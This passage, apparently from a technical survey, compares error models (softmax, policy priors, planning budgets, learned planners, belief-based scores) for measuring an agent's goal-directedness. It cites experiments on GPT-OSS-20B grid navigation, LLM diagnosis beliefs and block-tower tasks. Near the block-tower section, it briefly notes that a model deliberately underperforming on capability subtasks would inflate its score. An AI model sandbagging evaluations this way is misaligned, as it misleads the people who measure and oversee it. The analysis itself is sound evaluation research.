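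p(π) ∝ p₀(π) · exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected utility of policy π. The starting weights p₀ favour policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. Each observed action updates the policies' probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the new probabilities are used to predict the next action.

Suppose an ordinary softmax gives the longer route a probability of 20% every day, regardless of earlier choices. With the starting weights that Laidlaw and Dragan use, the probability of the longer route is instead 27% on the first day, 76% after one day on that route, and 94% after four.

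Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game about preparing and delivering soup. The recordings covered three kitchen layouts, and each game lasted about 1,200 time steps, or three minutes. The task was to predict each player's next action from the game so far. A Boltzmann-rational model did no better than random guessing in any layout. Without any prior data from human play, the policy model predicted almost as well as a network trained on other people's games.

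Two details make the result weaker evidence against the softmax. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, and a model can score much better just by predicting it often. When those actions were left out, the softmax did better, though the policy model still beat it. Laidlaw and Dragan also set β to 10 in advance, the lowest value at which the simulated players still earned much reward, whereas MEG would have fitted β.

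The policy model handles any error that recurs in the same situation, whatever causes it. It doesn't represent why a habit exists, so it can't predict what the walker would do if a third route opened. Laidlaw and Dragan also warn that it still assumes nearly optimal behaviour and may do badly for people whose behaviour is far from optimal.

### Running out of search

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that an agent that followed the softmax perfectly would have to know the exact value of every action. That is an odd way to model limited ability. In a maze, two exits can be equally far away while one is much harder to find, but a softmax over true values gives them the same probability.

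Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the limit into the planning itself. The agent works in a loop:

1. It draws a budget, the number of states it will examine.
2. It searches for a plan until it succeeds or the budget runs out.
3. It carries out the plan as far as it goes, even if the plan stops short of the goal.
4. It plans again from there, or earlier if something unexpected happens.

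The search is slightly random too. The agent examines state s next with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. The model therefore still uses a softmax, but applies it to the states the agent considers rather than the actions it takes.

This search model can explain an agent that uses its only key on the wrong door, or one that walks halfway to a gem before turning back for a key. Eight people judged the goals of agents on ten paths through mazes with doors, keys and gems. Six of the paths were inefficient or ended in failure. The judgements correlated at 0.89 with the search model's inferences and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann model. On one path where the agent turned back, the Boltzmann model kept giving the wrong gem a higher probability, because under that model an agent is fairly likely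 to undo an earlier step by chance.

Agreement with people isn't the same as accuracy, though. The table shows how often each model ranked the true goal first, after a quarter and after three quarters of the path:

| Task | Search model | Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|
| Doors, keys and gems | 74%, then 74% | 44%, then 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 78%, then 91% | 73%, then 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 65%, then 87% | 94%, then 100% |

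Both models had an advantage in this test. The Boltzmann model received the recorded paths beforehand and could concentrate its calculations on them, and the search model had generated the inefficient paths. The search model also depends on guessing correctly how the agent searches. When agents in the block task used a cruder estimate of distance than the observer assumed, accuracy at the later point fell from 87% to 43%.

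Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer the budget from behaviour. Their model adds up the predictions for every possible budget b, weighted by how often the agent has that budget:

π(a | s) = Σ p(b) · π(a | s; R, b)

This can take less computation than it seems to, because many search methods improve an answer step by step and can stop at any time. Running such a method once up to the largest budget also gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

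In a simulated maze with five exits, Jacob and colleagues created agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. Their model predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and inferred almost perfectly how far ahead each agent looked. The Boltzmann model's fitted β hardly differed between the agents that looked 1 and 20 steps ahead, so as a measure of competence it failed to capture the only difference between these agents.

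The researchers had generated that data with their own model, and on human data the gains were small. For chess moves, accuracy was 44.2% with an inferred budget and 43.8% with an established alternative that fits how widely players explore. In a game of describing colours to a partner, the budget model and a Boltzmann model were within a percentage point of each other. Despite these small gains, the inferred budgets varied in sensible ways, and were larger for stronger chess players, against stronger opponents and in slower games.

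A planning budget is attractive in a measure of goal-directedness because it is a single number that limits only how far ahead the agent plans. With a budget of one step, the short-sighted agent gets the maximum score. But a planning budget can't account for the mouse that always turns right. If the mouse's search finds the cheese, the mouse goes there, and if the search fails, both directions look the same to it. So no budget makes the mouse run away from cheese on its left.

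Later work extends the idea. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) combines limited search with a softmax over the values the search estimates, so β and the search budget both affect the agent's choices. *More Than Irrational* (2025) adds agents with limited memory, which earlier budget models mostly left out. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) measures how deeply language models reason in strategic games. For almost all the models, the depth their actions implied matched the depth in their written reasoning.

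### Letting the data choose the bias

Every model so far assumes a particular kind of error. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the kind of error as well. They represented the agent's planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. In principle, the network could learn any regular way of turning rewards into behaviour.

They simulated twelve agents on grids of 14 by 14 squares: an optimal one, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. From 8,000 policies per agent, the method had to infer the rewards. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the possible true reward this earned:

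| Assumption about the planner | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from 7,000 policies with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

Learning the bias beat assuming a wrong one, as long as the method had either known rewards or an optimal starting point. (Shah and colleagues were not enthusiastic even so, because the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and that loss outweighed the gain.)

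The last row is the most relevant to goal-directedness. Without a starting point, the method earned 2.6% for all twelve agents, as if the inferred rewards were unrelated to the agents. But it predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, while the version that started from an optimal planner predicted 64%. For the short-sighted agent, the figures were 63% and 56%. An observer who compared the two by log-probability or accuracy alone would have picked the version that had learned nothing useful about the goals.

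### What flexibility does to the mice

Adding settings to an error model while keeping the old ones can only improve the best fit. This can raise the scores of agents that pursue the goal badly, but also of systems that don't pursue it at all. Suppose β can be negative and can take one value when the cheese is on the right and another when it is on the left. For the mouse that always turns right, the best fit is then plus infinity when the cheese is on the right and minus infinity when it is on the left. This fit predicts every move, so the mouse gets the full score of 0.69 for pursuing cheese even though it ignores the cheese.

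Here are several mice, with a separate β for each combination of cheese position and lamp:

| Mouse | One β | β by situation | β by situation, never negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the cheese 80% of the time, slips at random | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Runs from the cheese when the lamp is on | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Always turns right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Always runs from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
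| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, the scores no longer depend on the goal being cheese. For any odds between two actions, some β reproduces them, so each mouse's score is its total non-randomness. Any other goal that distinguishes left from right in every situation would give the same scores.

Requiring β to be non-negative improves the result for the lamp mouse and fixes it for the mouse that always runs away. But the mouse that always turns right still scores 0.35, nearly twice as much as a mouse that seeks cheese and sometimes slips. Its habit leads to cheese in half of the trials, and it gets credit for those but no penalty for the rest, where β drops to zero.

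The Boltzmann model is more restrictive when there are more actions. An agent that always picks the middle of three options worth 0, 1 and 2 scores 0, because no β makes the middle option the most likely. Learned planners don't have this limit, since for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. An unrestricted search over planners therefore gives every system the maximum score for every goal.

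### Charging for freedom

One response is to penalize each extra setting, which averaging does automatically. Suppose the observer gives the right-turning mouse a separate success rate for each side and averages over all rates from 0 to 1. After 50 trials on each side, the record has an average probability of 1/51², which is 61.5 nats better than coin-tossing. The best-fitting rates would be 69.3 nats better, so the penalty for the extra freedom is only 7.9 nats.

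The penalty is small because it applies once per setting, not once per trial, and it becomes negligible as the record grows. If every trial had its own setting and success rate, the average probability of each move would be ½, and the mouse would gain nothing. A prior of this kind therefore prevents the observer from explaining away each event separately, but the observer can still explain away a habit with a single assumption.

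A prior can rule out the right-turning mouse only if it favours certain kinds of error, as Shah and colleagues did when they started from an optimal planner. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that absurd pairs of goal and planner are about as simple as any, so favouring simplicity is not enough. The observer has to know something about which mistakes agents of this type make. Zandonati and colleagues face the same problem with an open-ended set of goals when they infer what a person wants a robot to do from one to three demonstrations. They get their candidate goals from a model trained on images and language, which supplies common sense about what people usually want.

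### Taking the cheese away

Another remedy is to fix the error model on one set of tasks and test it on others. The choice of test matters, because turning the lamp on more often or running more trials would only confirm that the right-turning mouse behaves as before.

Removing the cheese is a better test. Both directions then have the same value, so a softmax for cheese predicts that the mouse is equally likely to turn left or right at any β, positive or negative. If the mouse keeps turning right, it has a habit that the goal doesn't explain. In general, the test should change which actions best serve the goal. Changing the surroundings isn't enough. In the results of Shah and colleagues, the least informed method predicted moves best even after the walls had changed, because the rewards had stayed where they were. A wrong goal and a wrong planner can predict well together, but the observer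 can expose them by combining the same planner with a *known* new goal.

This remedy requires some control over the task and an agent that notices the change. It also requires the bias to stay the same when the task changes. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks.

### A rival with the same freedom

The device hypothesis of Orseau and colleagues handles the right-turning mouse well if it includes a suitable device. A device that ignores the cheese and has one unknown rate of turning right gives 100 right turns an average probability of 1/101. The agent with a separate success rate for each side gives them 1/51², so the odds are about 26 to 1 in favour of the device.

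If the device may also respond to the side the cheese is on, its average probability is 1/51² as well. The two hypotheses then contain the same set of policies, so the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at one half, whatever it does. Comparison with a rival hypothesis can reveal a non-pursuer only if the agent hypothesis excludes something that the rival allows.

The set of devices can also be too rich. Orseau and colleagues consider every device that a computer program can describe, and treat shorter programs as more probable. One such program is an interpreter that takes a goal and plans for it, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that interpreter to the description. They suggest also penalising programs that take long to run. But this penalty would count the time devices spend planning and ignore the time agents do, so everything may look like an agent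 unless the observer penalises goals as well. The verdict then depends on how large the observer makes this second penalty.

A fairer rival is often the same flexible model with the goal taken out. In the example of the two routes, setting β to zero in Laidlaw and Dragan's formula leaves a model that learns habits but doesn't care about the length of the walk. Over four days, the hypothesis that the person wants a short walk does as follows:

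| Route taken each day | Gain over coin-tossing | Gain over the same model without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 2.25 | 0.47 |
| Longer | 0.99 | −0.78 |

A person who always takes the longer route gets credit for wanting a short walk when compared with coin-tossing, merely for being consistent, but loses score when compared with the rival. However, true pursuit also scores little in a repeated task. At this β, someone who takes the shorter route every day for years never gains more than 0.53 nats, because the rival soon learns the habit too. The goal adds more to the score only in situations where no habit has formed yet, so this remedy works best when combined with new tasks.

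Laidlaw and Dragan ran such a comparison on the Overcooked games. The version without a goal seemed to match the full model because it had mostly learned to predict "stay". With the "stay" actions left out, it predicted poorly, so knowing the players' goal had helped. This is better evidence that the goal matters than the comparison with random guessing, because a model can beat random guessing by learning that people often stand still.

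The table compares the error models, including the nested logit, by what they can explain. The last column gives the score for pursuing cheese that each one gives the mouse that always turns right, measured against random choice:

| Error model | Errors it handles | Errors it misses | Right-turning mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with one β | Random slips that become rarer as they cost more | Anything regular | 0 |
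| Nested logit | The same, when some options are near-copies | Anything regular | 0 |
| Uniform slips | Random slips at a fixed rate | Near misses, anything regular | 0 |
| β by situation | Uneven reliability, and any habit if there are two options | Habits of picking a middling option | 0.69 |
| Boltzmann distribution over policies | Any habit in a recurring situation | Errors in situations not seen before | Approaches 0.69 |
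| Planning budget | Short-sightedness, dead ends, turning back | False beliefs, habits unrelated to planning | 0 |
| Learned planner | Any bias that stays the same across tasks | Biases that change with the task | Up to 0.69, unless restricted |

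## Judging an agent by its own beliefs and abilities

A mouse whose map is shifted by one door opens the wrong door every time. An observer could call this a habit or a failure of search, but it is simpler to say that the mouse chooses perfectly and has the wrong map. To build this into the score, the observer keeps the softmax and applies it to the world as the agent believes it to be:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Σ b(w) · U(w, a))

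Here b(w) is the probability that the agent assigns to the world being in state w, and U(w, a) is the utility of action a in that state. If we replace the true map with the shifted one, a mouse facing n doors gets the full score of ln n.

False beliefs, like biases, can explain almost any behaviour, so the evidence for them has to come from something other than the actions being scored. With a language model, the observer can look for them inside the network or ask the model what it believes. Abilities raise the same problem, and the observer can test them on separate tasks.

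### A map decoded from the network

Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of 7 to 15 squares a side, ranging from open floors to mazes. The model received the whole grid as text before every step. They recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They then trained a *probe*, a small second network, to predict from these activations what each square contained.

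The guesses for all the squares make up a decoded map. The researchers took the most probable squares for the agent and the goal, worked out the best moves on that map, and checked whether the model had made one of them:

| Squares per side | Moves that were best on the true grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
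| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column averages 57.9%. The share was 88.4% on grids with few walls but only 37.4% in mazes, where a third of all moves were wrong. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

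A softmax on the true grid models every wrong move as a slip and predicts only that slips are rarer when they waste more steps. Bumping into a wall wastes one step and walking the wrong way wastes two, so bumps should be more common. It does not predict that wrong moves will agree with the map decoded from the network, but some would agree by chance. If each map has one best move out of four, a random wrong move fits the decoded map at most one time in three. On open ground, where two moves are often equally good, the share can be higher. The figure for mazes is close to the one-in-three limit.

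The decoded map also fails to explain many moves that the true grid explains. The researchers' percentages imply that on the largest grids, about 13% of all moves were right only on the decoded map and about 13% were right only on the true grid. On the smallest grids, the figures are about 1% and 9%. Replacing the true grid with the decoded map therefore gains nothing overall. If one move in four is best and all mistakes are equally bad, the model scores about 0.63 nats per move on the largest grids with either map. It would have scored about 1.00 if the decoded map had explained the same mistakes as well as every move that the true grid explains.

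Errors in the probe may explain this. It identified about 70% of squares correctly, often marked several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal, and was poor at finding walls. When the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, more moves fitted the decoded maps than fitted the true grid. But allowing more positions would also make more random moves fit, so this comparison needs a baseline.

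It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. The researchers replaced activations from one run with activations from another in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Doing this in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while doing it in all layers always did.

### A pull that no map explains

Beliefs about the grid don't explain why 75% of the model's wrong moves went towards the key when there was no door to open. The key still has no value if the model's map is perfectly accurate. Under a softmax policy for reaching the goal, steps towards the key would be no more common than other equally bad mistakes, so roughly half of the wrong moves on open ground would go towards it. This difference barely affects the known-goal score because 97.2% of the moves on these grids were correct, so the pull towards the key ends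 up in the residual.

When one of two equally short routes contained the key, taking it was not a mistake. The softmax predicts that the model will take both routes equally often, and the model's preference for the one with the key doesn't change its expected utility.

Some of the same researchers returned to GPT-OSS-20B later in the year. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied 3,194 decisions on a grid of 9 by 9 squares with a key and a locked door. They split the value that an action loses into two parts:

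- the *belief-action gap*, which is how much worse the action is than the best single action given the decoded beliefs;
- the value of perfect information, which is how much more the agent could expect if it knew its true state before choosing.

The shifted mouse has no belief-action gap because it takes the best action given its map. GPT-OSS-20B's gap was 0.47 when it had to answer immediately and 0.27 after reasoning, although its position was harder to decode after reasoning. The model therefore acted more consistently with its decoded beliefs even though it didn't represent its position more clearly.

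These numbers depend on a Boltzmann model with β fixed at 1, which Okcu and colleagues used to infer the values of states from the agent's own choices. The inferred values predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two stages, so the two gaps may be in different units.

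Their questions to the model give more direct evidence that false beliefs explain only part of its behaviour. They asked it about its surroundings at many points in its reasoning and tracked which move it favoured. The favoured move changed 682 times, but at least one of six answers about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In three examples, the model correctly reported a wall and walked into it anyway.

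### Asking for beliefs without assuming a softmax

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test stated beliefs with a much weaker error model. They asked language models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the choice, two things should follow:

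- Once an observer knows the stated probability, the model's choice should reveal nothing more about whether the patient really has the condition.
- As the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that are worth more when the condition is present.

Yamin and colleagues prove that both conditions hold exactly when some utility function and some error model from a broad class could have produced the choices from the stated beliefs. The class includes the softmax, Thurstone's noisy valuations and several models of costly information, so the test doesn't assume a particular error model.

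They ran it on GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout, using four diagnostic tasks with 200 cases each. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choice contained information about the patient that the stated probability did not, though usually only a little. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by 15% on average for Llama-4 and by 5% to 6% for the others. Choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly in the wrong direction in one.

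The test shows whether stated beliefs are good enough to put into a score, but an observer still has to compute the score. Passing the test is not evidence of pursuing a goal, because a model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would satisfy both conditions, just as the behavior of a machine with one working lever is consistent with any belief.

### Testing abilities first

An agent may also have correct beliefs and lack the skill to act on them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* handles this case by measuring a model's abilities separately. It defines goal-directedness as the tendency to use available abilities and resources for a given goal:

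GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the agent's average reward on a task, R₀ is the average reward from choosing at random, and R_c is the highest average reward that an agent with the same relevant abilities could earn. A negative score means the agent did worse than random choice.

The tasks use three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In the simplest, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. With four blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model estimates heights well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.5 cm. It gets 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over chance, or 75%. Its goal-directedness is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83, because its estimates would allow an improvement of only 1.8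 cm.

To find R_c, the researchers first asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of this size for every block and stacks the two that seem tallest. The other main tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Each had its own subtasks, such as listing possible arrangements or building a specified one.

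The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. An online commentary, *GDM paper*, puts these two above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It objects that scores this close to the maximum leave little room to compare later models, so repeating the test on today's models would require harder tasks.

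The most common failure was careless measurement. Every model took fewer readings per block when finding the height was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without them. Under a Boltzmann model, the resulting bad tower would count as a random error.

The ranking differs from one based on raw performance. No model built two equal towers perfectly under disturbances, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on that task because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when tested on that alone, but no better than the others at the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but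 it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

Conversation length alone doesn't explain the shortfall on the full task. The researchers had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the full task, and the models generally did better this way.

The measure depends on how well the subtasks reveal ability. A model that is as careless in the subtasks as in the full task gets a low R_c and therefore a high score, and so does one that deliberately underperforms throughout. The lamp mouse's score depends on the test conditions. If the observer tests its ability in the dark, the mouse never fails, so its usual success rate of 80% gives a goal-directedness of 0.6. If the lamp is on as often as usual during the test, its measured ability is also 80% and it scores 1. The observer has to decide whether running from the lamp is a limit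 on the mouse's ability or a failure to use it.

### The sampling temperature is not 1/β

At each step, a language model's network gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a number z, and the software picks a token with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the *sampling temperature*. This softmax has the same form as Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/T, but z is not a utility, and whoever runs the model can change T without changing the network.

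Suppose a language model controls the mouse, answers with a single token, and gives "towards" a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1:

| Temperature | Probability of "towards" | Known-goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 88% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.06 |

The score depends on both the network and its settings, so anyone who reports it should report the settings too. For single-token answers, multiplying the fitted β by T corrects it and gives 0.69 in all but the first row.

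This correction fails once the model reasons in writing, because the temperature then affects hundreds of tokens before the answer. By the time the model names its action, it has usually made its choice in the text, so the action's token has a probability close to 1 whether the choice is good or bad. An observer who read the policy from that token would conclude that the model hardly ever acts at random. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced an answer. The move that the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter, so the apparent β depends on the point at which the observer measures it.

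Arghal and colleagues therefore ran the model ten times on each grid at a temperature of 0.7 and counted its actions. With enough samples, counting gives the right policy, but after ten choices in the same square, a model that picked among four moves at random would appear to have about 0.16 nats of structure.

There is a better reason to expect something like a softmax in language models. Yamin and colleagues point out that many training methods maximize reward while penalizing departure from an earlier version of the model. The ideal result is Ortega and Braun's formula, p₀(a) · exp(βU(a)), with the earlier model as p₀. β then reflects the strength of the penalty, and the natural baseline is the earlier model instead of the uniform policy.

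### Consistent errors and random errors

Repeated runs also allow a more basic test of the Boltzmann assumption, which is whether a model makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

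For a task that the agent passes with probability q, the squared error is 1 − q, which splits into a bias² of (1 − q)² and a variance of q(1 − q). The mouse that slips at random in 20% of trials has an error of 0.04 + 0.16, so its incoherence, the variance's share of the error, is 80%. The lamp mouse always succeeds in the dark and always fails in the light, so its error of 0.20 is all bias and its incoherence is 0. MEG gives both mice 0.19. But an observer who didn't record the lamp would find an incoherence of 80% for both, so this measure, like the residual, can't distinguish the two mice without that record.

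Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, programming tasks with automatic tests, and questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. Hard questions take longer, so they also split the answers to each science question at the median length. The random share of errors was clearly larger in the longer half, but accuracy was about the same. This controls for difficulty but perhaps not for everything, since on some questions a long argument can plausibly lead to a wider range of answers than a short one.

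Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Compared with smaller models, their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on long tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that incoherence measures a share of error, not its size, so a model with tiny errors can count as highly incoherent and a rock counts as perfectly coherent. The formula for a single task supports this objection. If a model's success rate is q, its incoherence is q(1 − q)/(1 − q), which equals q, so a model that improves from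 passing 10% of the time to passing 90% of the time becomes more "incoherent".

A consistent error need not come from a wrong goal either. A model that has learned a fact incorrectly will give the same wrong answer thirty times, and the split counts this as bias. The same network's errors also become consistent if the software always picks the most likely token and the prompt never changes, because this removes nearly all of the variance.

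An occasional error can still have a direction. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. If an observer counts each pickup as a failure, and the chance of a pickup is the same on every grid, the split classifies 83% of the error as random, even though the model picked up the same object each time it failed.
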